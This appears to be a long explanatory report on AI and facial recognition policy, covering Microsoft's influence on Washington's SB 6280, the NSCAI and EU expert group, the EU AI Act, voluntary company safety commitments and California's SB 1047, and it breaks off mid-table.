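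Microsoft had helped draft the bill but opposed the House version. According to MacSurfer's *Microsoft Looms Over the Privacy Debate in Its Home State*, a copy of a January 2020 WIRED article, House members had added a provision that required companies to certify, before deployment, that their technology worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft was willing to let others test its product, but it opposed making a passing result a legal requirement.

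One reasonable objection to requiring equal accuracy is that no system performs identically on every group. A rival bill of the same year was especially open to this objection because it required tests to show "no statistically significant variation" between groups, and a large enough test will detect even trivial differences. With 500,000 images per group, for example, error rates of 0.10% and 0.12% would differ significantly. But Microsoft could have proposed a limit on the size of the difference. Smith had asked in July 2018 whether the law should set minimum levels of accuracy, but his December proposals did not include any.

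### Moratoriums and San Francisco's ban

The rival bill, Washington State's *Senate Bill 5528* (2019), would have stopped all state and local agencies from using facial recognition. They could resume only after the attorney general had certified the tests, a task force representing communities with a history of being under surveillance had reported, and the legislature had passed a new law. People whom an agency scanned illegally could sue for at least $1,000. One of the bill's three sponsors was Joe Nguyen, a first-term Democrat who also worked as a Microsoft program manager.

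Legislators narrowed a similar House bill, HB 1654, considerably before it died. The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019) no longer included the moratorium. Its main remaining rule was that a facial recognition match could not be the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion police need for an arrest or a search warrant.

San Francisco went further on 14 May 2019, when its Board of Supervisors voted eight to one to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban did not cover private businesses or federal agencies. A ban is much easier to understand than a set of conditions because nobody has to decide whether a human review was meaningful or a report complete. But this one ended useful applications along with harmful ones, and within months the supervisors had to amend it because city employees had iPhones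 that unlocked with a face scan.

San Francisco's ban had little effect on the city's police at first, because they were not using facial recognition when it passed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that they had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches despite the ban, though none produced a match.

### SB 6280 and its sponsor

In January 2020 Nguyen introduced SB 6280, which regulated government use of facial recognition instead of suspending it. A separate privacy bill, SB 6281, covered businesses. At the first hearing, on 15 January, Ryan Harkins, a Microsoft policy director, spoke in favour of Nguyen's bill while Nguyen sat among the senators.

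Nguyen told WIRED that his work on facial recognition came from concern about misuse, not from his job. Washington's legislators are part-time, and he said he had three children and a mortgage. His sponsorship of the 2019 moratorium supports his account, because Microsoft wanted regulation rather than a ban. But it also means he moved within a year from the ACLU's position to one close to his employer's.

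News reports emphasized Nguyen's job at Microsoft. OneZero's *A Microsoft Employee Literally Wrote Washington's Facial Recognition Law* put it in the headline, although nine other senators sponsored the bill with him. Better but less noticed evidence of the company's influence comes from Biometric Update's *Washington State restricts facial recognition use with passage of Microsoft-backed law*, which reported that a Microsoft lobbyist was giving legislators in Hawaii a draft of the Washington bill in late 2019, before Nguyen had introduced it. Microsoft must at least have seen the text early, and it was already treating the bill as a model for other states.

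Opponents disagreed about whether the bill restricted facial recognition too little or too much. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 6280* (2020) lists among the opponents the ACLU, two speakers from the University of Washington's law school, the police chiefs' association, and Motorola, which sells surveillance systems. The ACLU's Jennifer Lee wanted a pause until the public could decide whether it wanted the technology at all. The police chiefs thought a warrant unnecessary because nobody can expect privacy in public, and Motorola considered it too onerous. Axon, which makes police body cameras, worried that outside testing could expose trade secrets.

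At a House hearing in February, one opponent compared facial recognition to plutonium, which has a few good uses but is otherwise toxic. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020), industry critics said that the testing rule would put small developers at a disadvantage, because most made programs for government and did not offer them publicly. They wanted to be able to use NIST's tests instead. Stigler's theory of regulation predicts this sort of burden on smaller rivals, though it is fair to expect a company selling software to the police to let others test it.

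The House then rewrote the bill. Its version would have:

- suspended existing uses of facial recognition until agencies complied
- required a city council or similar body to approve each agency's plans
- let people sue agencies that broke the rules
- applied rules to businesses, with damages of at least $7,500 per violation

The House passed this version 63 to 33. The Senate refused it, and negotiators from the two chambers produced a compromise without any of these four provisions. The compromise passed 53 to 43 in the House and 27 to 21 in the Senate. Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March 2020, but vetoed a task force that would have studied the technology and given community representatives a formal role.

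### The law compared with Microsoft's proposals

| Microsoft's proposal, December 2018 | The law as enacted |
|---|---|
| Vendors explain what their systems can and cannot do | Agencies publish accountability reports; vendors disclose complaints of bias |
| Vendors open their systems to independent tests | Vendors to agencies must do so, and must act on material unfair differences within 90 days |
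| Trained people review decisions with serious consequences | Agencies must do this; businesses need not |
| Users obey discrimination law | Agencies may not apply the technology to people because of protected characteristics, or use it to record how they exercise free speech |
| Businesses post notices, and entering counts as consent | No such rule for businesses |
| Police need a court order or an emergency for ongoing surveillance of specified people | Agencies need a warrant, urgent circumstances, or a court order to find a missing person or identify a dead one |

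Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 6280* (2020) explains that the law's surveillance rule also covers identifying people in real or near-real time, whereas Microsoft had mentioned only continuous surveillance of particular people. Police must disclose their use of facial recognition to criminal defendants before trial. The law also keeps the probable cause rule from HB 1654.

The accountability report is the law's main addition to the December proposals. Before an agency buys or uses a system, it must publish its purpose for the system and write a report on the system's false matches, data security and testing. The public can comment, and the agency must update the report every two years. A council or similar body receives the report and posts it online, but does not have to approve it. Agencies already using facial recognition could keep using it. According to guidance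 from MRSC, which advises Washington's local governments, these agencies must study a system only when their current contract for it expires.

The law therefore restricted Microsoft's government customers more than the company had proposed, and its business customers less. Orrick's *Tale of Two Acts* (2020) reported that SB 6281, which contained the rules for shops, failed largely because legislators disagreed over whether consumers should be able to sue. Microsoft had supported the Senate's version, which did not allow such lawsuits. Under the law that passed, public agencies had to do most of the work. Vendors mainly had to provide access for testing and respond to bad results, which was easier for Microsoft because its software had just done well in NIST's tests.

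### Whether a weak law displaced a stronger one

The ACLU of Washington argued that the law would make facial recognition look legitimate and help it spread. It preferred a moratorium under which the people most affected decided "if, and not just how" agencies used the technology. It objected that the law allowed many uses without a warrant, and that agencies would face no consequences for ignoring their duties. It was also alarmed that an agency could use facial recognition in deciding whether someone received housing, health care or food, as long as a person had the authority to change the decision.

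The last objection is well founded, although the law restricted such decisions rather than creating a new power to make them. People tend to accept a computer's answer. Maria De-Arteaga, who studies human oversight of AI at the University of Texas at Austin, told Quartz in *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* that having a human reviewer guarantees nothing by itself. Much depends on the reviewer's training and time for each case. The law requires periodic training but sets no minimum review time.

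Smith replied on the day of the signing in Microsoft's *Finally, progress on regulating facial recognition*. He wrote that no government had previously passed specific controls that allowed facial recognition while regulating its risks. He blamed earlier failures on arguments over whether to ban the technology, and thought legislators had succeeded by asking instead how agencies should use it.

His claim is mostly right about local police but less so about state agencies. State agencies already needed a person's consent to collect a scan of their face, unless another law authorized it, according to training slides from Washington State (2023). Some of the new duties are also easier to enforce than others. A judge can refuse a surveillance warrant, and a defendant who learns about a match can challenge it in court. But the ACLU was close to the truth about the accountability reports, because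 the law provides no penalty if an agency writes a poor one and gives residents no express right to sue.

It is harder to show that the law displaced a moratorium. A House committee had already removed the moratorium from HB 1654 in 2019. A 2020 House bill for a three-and-a-half-year pause did not become law either, and Smith later thanked its sponsor, Debra Entenman, for her work on SB 6280. The new law also did not prevent local bans. In June 2021, King County, which includes Seattle, banned its departments from using facial recognition, and Bellingham voters approved a ban that November.

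The clearer loss for Washington was the House version of SB 6280, which had passed the House comfortably. It would have kept the technology legal but given councils a veto and residents a right to sue. The public voting record doesn't show whether Microsoft caused the Senate to reject it. Still, the evidence of company influence is stronger here than for the federal measurement law, because Microsoft published the main ideas first, had the text early, lobbied for the bill and had opposed a stricter version the year before.

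Microsoft also hoped to repeat its success in other states. Legislators in California, Maryland, Idaho and South Dakota introduced bills in 2020 with nearly identical wording on human review. Jameson Spivack of Georgetown University told Quartz that acting before others demanded bans allowed companies "to steer the conversation better". The California bill died in committee in June 2020.

### The pauses of June 2020

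Public protest soon led companies to restrict facial recognition sales on their own, which Microsoft had said they should not have to do. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, IBM's chief executive told Congress on 8 June that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its product, exempting groups that searched for missing children and trafficking victims. On 11 June Smith said Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights.

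Ten weeks after Smith praised Washington's law as a way for police to use facial recognition safely, Microsoft pledged not to sell the technology to police, even in that state. Smith said the company had not been selling it to US police departments, so the pledge cost little immediate revenue. Police could still buy from specialist suppliers such as NEC and Clearview AI, much as he had predicted in 2018.

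| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stop offering general-purpose facial recognition | Won a British government contract in 2023 worth about £55 million that included face matching |
| Amazon | Pause police use for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in May 2021 |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police until a national law | Extended the restriction in 2024 to OpenAI models sold through its cloud |

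IBM's promise restricted it the least in practice. Police and immigration officers were among the intended users of its British system, which the company said was not general-purpose and did not conduct mass surveillance. Amazon's pause still allowed other government work. In early 2024, the Justice Department listed a project that the FBI was starting with the same Amazon product. The project may not have involved matching faces, because the product can also find objects in images. Microsoft's promise lasted partly because it was tied to a national law, which Congress had still not passed when the company widened its restriction in 2024.

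### How the law has worked

SB 6280 took effect on 1 July 2021, when Amazon and Microsoft were both withholding facial recognition from police, so its rules for police suppliers mainly affected other companies.

The law's results are hard to measure. State agencies file their notices and accountability reports with a technology board, which must publish them on WaTech's *Facial Recognition* page. Local agencies, including city police, report to their own councils, and Washington has 39 counties and about 280 cities and towns. The law appoints no one to check that every agency has filed, and the governor vetoed the task force that might have studied the whole system. Judges must report surveillance warrants to the state supreme court, but those reports exclude ordinary searches with a photograph. Washington therefore has no official count of how often its police search for a face or how often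 they identify the wrong person.

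## Company executives on government advisory bodies in the United States and Europe

In 2018 the United States and the European Union (EU) each set up an official advisory body for AI, and company staff sat on both. Members of such bodies help write recommendations over months or years, while a hearing witness advises legislators for only a few minutes. Congress later mostly authorized spending and reorganized agencies, whereas the EU passed a law that binds AI companies.

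### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence act of August 2018. It told the commission to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defence, and to review subjects including ethics. Congressional committee leaders chose 12 of the 15 members, the Pentagon chose two and the Commerce Department one, according to Inside Defense, a trade publication.

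The commission's chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who already led a Pentagon advisory board. Four members held senior jobs at large technology companies: Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, Andrew Moore at Google, Andy Jassy at Amazon and Safra Catz at Oracle. Amazon and Oracle were then fighting in court over a large Pentagon cloud computing contract. Horvitz, Moore and a third commissioner, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had been three of the four witnesses at the Senate's 2016 hearing on AI.

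Senator Martin Heinrich, who later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, nearly joined the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that he could not serve. The head of In-Q-Tel, a venture fund backed by the CIA, took his place. No similar objection excluded executives whose companies might profit from the commission's advice.

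### From draft text to defence act

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, published in March 2020 before the commission's final report, included an appendix of draft legislative language. This was almost a pure legislative subsidy, except that the government funded the work.

Congress used some of NSCAI's advice in the defence act for fiscal 2021, which also gave NIST its role in AI. NSCAI had proposed a senior steering committee on emerging technology, and section 236 permitted the defence secretary to set one up, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. NSCAI had also suggested piloting a national pool of computing power and data for researchers, and the act created a task force to plan one, though other groups had wanted this too and share the credit. In September 2021, NSCAI claimed on Twitter that its work had "inspired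 hundreds of bills", according to Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*.

The commissioners approved their 756-page final report on 1 March 2021. They wanted the government to double its spending on AI research outside defence every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in making computer chips and to triple the number of its national AI research institutes. In 2024, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* still urged Congress to reach the $32 billion target "as soon as possible".

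The safeguards the report recommended, including risk assessments and an independent auditor, covered only the government's own use of AI. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they expected Russia and China to ignore it. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told VentureBeat that the commission should have insisted on civil rights protections before agencies deployed AI systems widely (*National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*).

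### The lawsuit over closed meetings

The full commission held five meetings between March 2019 and January 2020, all closed to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, asked for the commission's records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019 after getting neither.

The dispute involved the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to hand over existing records on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and publish their papers. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden held that the Freedom of Information Act covered NSCAI because Congress had made it an establishment in the executive branch. He likened the government's invitation not to read the law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child" (quoted in EPIC, 2019).

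The government then argued that a body covered by the first law could not also be covered by the second. McFadden, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, rejected this argument on 1 June 2020 in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. He reasoned that one law was backward-looking and the other forward-looking, and that NSCAI could comply with both.

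As a fallback, the government cited the advisory committee law's exemption for bodies made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The commissioners were technically federal employees, but McFadden replied that they worked for a temporary organization, had other jobs and met only every other month. If such people counted as permanent staff, he wrote, the law would be "rather easy to avoid", since an agency could put private citizens on its payroll for a while. He ruled that NSCAI had to give notice of its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available.

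The *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) describes transparency as one of the commission's two guiding principles. It lists five public sessions lasting about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages released in response to requests, and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. This is a respectable record for a body working on national security, but the government had argued in court that neither the Freedom of Information Act nor the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to NSCAI. The ruling that required open meetings came too late for some important work, including the first draft legislation, which NSCAI sent to Congress in March 2020 before it had held a public meeting.

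### Schmidt's investments

In December 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to the defence secretary about Schmidt's investments. Citing the news site Protocol, Warren (2022) wrote that he and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies, which could benefit from the spending NSCAI recommended. His venture firm had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had made eligible for up to $950 million in contracts. The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while Schmidt was chairing NSCAI.

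Warren asked whether anyone had waived ethics rules for Schmidt or told him to sell investments. Federal law makes it a crime for commissioners to take a substantial part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances. Her letter did not identify a contract he had steered. Advice to spend more on AI in general usually falls outside that law because it affects too broad a group, so an adviser can follow the rules while having a large financial stake in the advice.

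NSCAI defended itself by saying that its members were diverse and bipartisan, had reached consensus, and had consulted widely with civil society as well as business. Schmidt had filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, but Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, wrote that the government withheld the whole form, so the public could not compare Schmidt's investments with the commission's recommendations.

Moore and Horvitz, who worked for Google and Microsoft, abstained on two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest. One chapter covered the foundations of military AI and the other covered government investment in AI research, so abstaining was sensible. VentureBeat mentioned no abstention by Jassy or Catz, whose companies also sold cloud computing. Abstaining from the final vote is a limited remedy for people who have spent two years helping to shape a report.

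### Europe's High-Level Expert Group

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 after an open call for applicants. Companies and business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and the online retailer Zalando, held close to half of the 52 seats. The group also included academics, a consumer organization and the digital rights group Access Now. Its chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. The group published a draft of its ethics guidelines and took public comments before finishing them, and EPIC contrasted this practice with NSCAI's secrecy.

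The final guidelines, which were voluntary, came out on 8 April 2019. They describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but do not address what is lawful. They contain seven requirements, such as human oversight, transparency and fairness, and a long checklist for developers to try out.

On 26 June 2019, the group released 33 policy and investment recommendations. Like NSCAI, it wanted more money for research, training and computing. But it also recommended regulating AI according to risk and banning large-scale scoring of individuals. Its industry members would have welcomed its warning against unnecessarily prescriptive rules.

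### How "red lines" became "critical concerns"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented Europe's universities in the group. He wrote about the guidelines in an essay for the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. His task was to work with Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at Zalando, to draw up "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control.

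According to Metzinger, Ala-Pietilä gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a positive vision, then insisted on cutting "red lines" as well. Three of the lines disappeared and the others became weaker. The published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead.

This account comes from Metzinger, a disappointed member, but the guidelines do use the softer phrase. Haggstrom (2019), a collaborator whose suggestions the group had left out, shared his disappointment. A Zalando employee had helped draft the red lines, so the dispute was not simply between philosophers and companies.

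Metzinger called the result ethics washing. The term describes companies that publish ethical principles to "wash away" concerns about their conduct (van Maanen, 2022, *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*). Metzinger wrote that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time", distracting the public and delaying effective regulation. Whittaker made much the same complaint to Congress that June.

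In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation*, he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" but also the "best thing we have on the planet right now". In the passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he argued that only the new European Commission, due to start work later that year, could realistically set convincing red lines.

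### From guidelines to the AI Act

Defenders reply that the guidelines prepared the ground for binding law. The group had written that its guidelines were not meant to replace or deter regulation. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. She missed that deadline, but in February 2020 she published a White Paper, or discussion document, that outlined compulsory requirements for high-risk AI.

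Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the European Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. In a German version, *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, they asked whether the ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements. Most reappear in the Act as duties for makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit or policing.

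| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to supervise and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity duties |
| Privacy and data governance | Standards for training data; existing privacy law still applies |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions; labels for deepfakes |
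| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; some users must assess effects on people's rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Risk management, assessment before sale, fines |

The EU's AI Act adopted only some of the red lines. Since February 2025 it has banned harmful forms of social scoring, by companies as well as governments. It exempts military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. It has no general ban on AI that people cannot understand or control, although it regulates the risks of the most capable models.

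The defenders are therefore largely right that Europe's ethics work did not displace law. The textual link between that work and the law is much firmer than anything connecting Clark's testimony to NIST's duties. But Metzinger's point about time has some merit, because nearly six years passed between the guidelines and the first bans. EU lawmaking is slow anyway, and nobody can say how much sooner this law would have come without the guidelines.

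### What companies lobbied to change

Companies continued to influence the AI Act after the expert group. The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, so it contained little about models like GPT-3, which has thousands of uses. When legislators began to fill this gap, OpenAI objected to some of their ideas.

Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. An official with knowledge of the meeting said OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). That September the company sent a seven-page paper, which TIME obtained through freedom of information requests. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it accepted that people could use the model in high-risk ways. It described its precautions at length and called them "industry-leading".

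| OpenAI's request in September 2022 | The law as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Met: general-purpose models have separate duties |
| Drop an amendment making some generators of realistic text and images high-risk | Met: labelling duties apply instead |
| Exempt minor uses in work and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Largely met: narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless the system profiles people |
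| Allow quick safety updates without a long new assessment | Partly met: changes planned and assessed in advance need no new assessment, as in the 2021 proposal |

Perrigo compared the paper with the version the European Parliament approved in June 2023, and Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

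OpenAI had a reasonable argument on some points. A program that drafts exam questions for a teacher to check is less dangerous than one that decides who passes. The match between OpenAI's requests and the law also does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the heaviest duties on companies that apply AI to risky tasks. But that approach would have moved the burden from large developers to their customers, which are often smaller. While OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation in 2023, few people knew what the company had asked for in private.

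European companies lobbied as well. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising developers, argued against strict rules. Late in 2023 their governments and Italy's proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct that developers would write for themselves. The European Parliament's negotiators refused, and the final law kept binding duties. It exempted freely available open models from some of them, unless the models were powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

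### Enforcement powers since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers must document their models, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also test for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

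For the first year, the European Commission could not fine a developer that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and evaluate models, with access to source code if necessary, and it can appoint independent experts to help. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

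METR could examine Anthropic's internal evidence only because Anthropic agreed, whereas a developer that refuses the European Commission risks a fine. Developers can also voluntarily sign an official code of practice and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Meta declined but must still comply with the Act.

The law applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market and exempts research before that point. Clark and Whittlestone's 2021 monitoring proposal also largely leaves out unreleased models.

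### Why the two bodies preceded different laws

Business held a larger share of the European group than the big technology companies held of NSCAI, yet Europe produced the stricter law, so the number of company seats does not explain the difference. The kind of company may have mattered more. Google and IBM had seats in the European group, but so did Bosch and Zalando, which mainly used AI in other products and services and had less to gain from selling it to governments.

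The two bodies' mandates explain what they wrote better than they explain what became law. Congress asked NSCAI how to advance AI for national security, so its focus on money, talent and China was predictable. The European Commission asked its group for ethics guidelines and policy advice, not a draft statute, and the group deliberately left the law out of its guidelines. The Commission then chose to turn those guidelines into a bill.

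Staffing is another plausible explanation. The European Commission has officials who specialize in technology policy and drafting legislation, and it has a near monopoly on proposing EU laws. Congress had closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and NSCAI offered it finished legislative text. But Washington State's part-time legislature still passed a binding facial recognition law in 2020, with help from Microsoft. A lack of staff probably affects whose draft a legislature uses more than whether it acts.

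Europe's existing product law better explains the form of the AI Act. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices already had to assess their products against EU requirements before selling them, and the Act applied the same method to high-risk AI. The United States regulates some products this way, including many medical devices, but has no equivalent system across industries, so Congress would have had to build more from scratch. Product law explains the rules for general-purpose models less well, because a model with thousands of possible uses is hard to assess in this way.

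Much of the remaining difference probably comes from whose companies would bear the cost of regulation. Most leading AI developers were American, and NSCAI treated their success as a matter of national security. European politicians had less to lose by regulating them and could hope to benefit. Metzinger told the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, and that the idea was to sell trustworthy AI as a European speciality. The dispute of late 2023 supports this explanation. France and Germany backed the Act's general approach but argued for self-regulation of general-purpose models once they had developers of their own to protect.

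## Voluntary promises and frontier AI laws, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, the leading AI companies made public promises about safety, and several asked governments to regulate AI. Those statements carried little risk for the companies when no legislature was close to passing a law. Their behavior once California and New York had bills ready is better evidence of what they wanted.

### Google's weapons pledge

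In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google did not renew the contract and published its AI Principles, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The principles listed four "applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights. A year later, Meredith Whittaker complained to Congress that no public body enforced such promises.

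The list was still on Google's website on 30 January 2025, according to Tiku and De Vynck's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google removed it on 4 February. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) quotes the replacement, in which Google promises due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A spokesperson answered reporters' questions by sending them a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025).

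The pledge stood for more than six years, longer than many technology statutes go without amendment, but Google could withdraw it without anyone's agreement by editing a web page. Congress can abandon a rule too, as it did in 2022 when it repealed the annual updates on deepfakes, but repeal takes a recorded vote and gives opponents a chance to object. Because Google withdrew the promise openly, the Federal Trade Commission would also have struggled to treat the change as deception. The removal doesn't prove that Google immediately started building weapons.

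### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous faults, a practice called red-teaming
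- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognize audio and images made by AI
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study AI's risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

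The first version covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". This excluded GPT-4 and every other model then on sale, and a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could have argued that the promises did not apply to its models. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the companies had kept the eight commitments by splitting them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They based their answers on what each company had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and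 the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September.

| What a company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report its models' capabilities | 16 |
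| Report uses its models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with government | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Wang and colleagues did not count executives' testimony to Congress, since they wanted evidence that a company had shared non-public information.

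The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three. The average is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section, and only the lower figure fits the individual companies' scores. Secrecy explains part of this result, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. It explains less of the low average for rewarding outsiders who find flaws (34%), because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

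These percentages measure public evidence, so a company may have done more than its score suggests. A score can also be higher than a company deserves. A firm that made no audio or images received full marks for labelling them, and Meta received credit for protecting children because it partnered with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse. More seriously, the scores don't measure whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without making the promises. The White House had asked for no progress reports, so nobody had recorded what the companies were doing before they signed.

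### Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for much stricter rules than these. He said government intervention would be critical as models became more powerful. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape into the wild, and independent experts would audit companies against those standards.

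Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and persistent critic of OpenAI, also wanted a new agency. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, saw no need for one and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Marcus had no stake in OpenAI, so his agreement with Altman is some evidence that Altman gave his advice in good faith. But a licensing system can protect established companies from new competitors. Altman tried to meet that objection by saying that the rules should not burden start-ups and open-source developers below the threshold.

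The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law that September. Congress did not pass one.

Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if the United States followed Europe and required government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He accepted that some regulation was good but wanted a single light federal framework, and said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules.

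The two positions are partly compatible. In 2023 Altman was talking about the most powerful systems, while Cruz was asking about a heavy-handed process for AI as a whole. But a licence that an agency can refuse is a form of advance approval, and in 2025 Altman was no longer asking for one. He may have changed his mind about the balance of risks, because a new administration was hostile to regulation and a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington in January. OpenAI also had far more revenue to lose. In 2022, before the first hearing, the company had already privately asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk.

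### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first serious American test of the companies' support for regulation. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The bill covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, which it defined as models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train.

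The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the model while it was under the developer's control, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. It would also have required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers and let the state attorney general sue.

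In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it to rely less on policing before any harm occurred and more on punishment afterwards. Wiener agreed to much of this in August.

| Anthropic's request | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Drop the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator | Met, though a nine-member board would still advise and set some rules |
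| Penalize developers only after harm, or when it is imminent | Largely met; the attorney general could still ask a court to order compliance |
| Judge a developer's care partly by the quality of its safety plan | Met |

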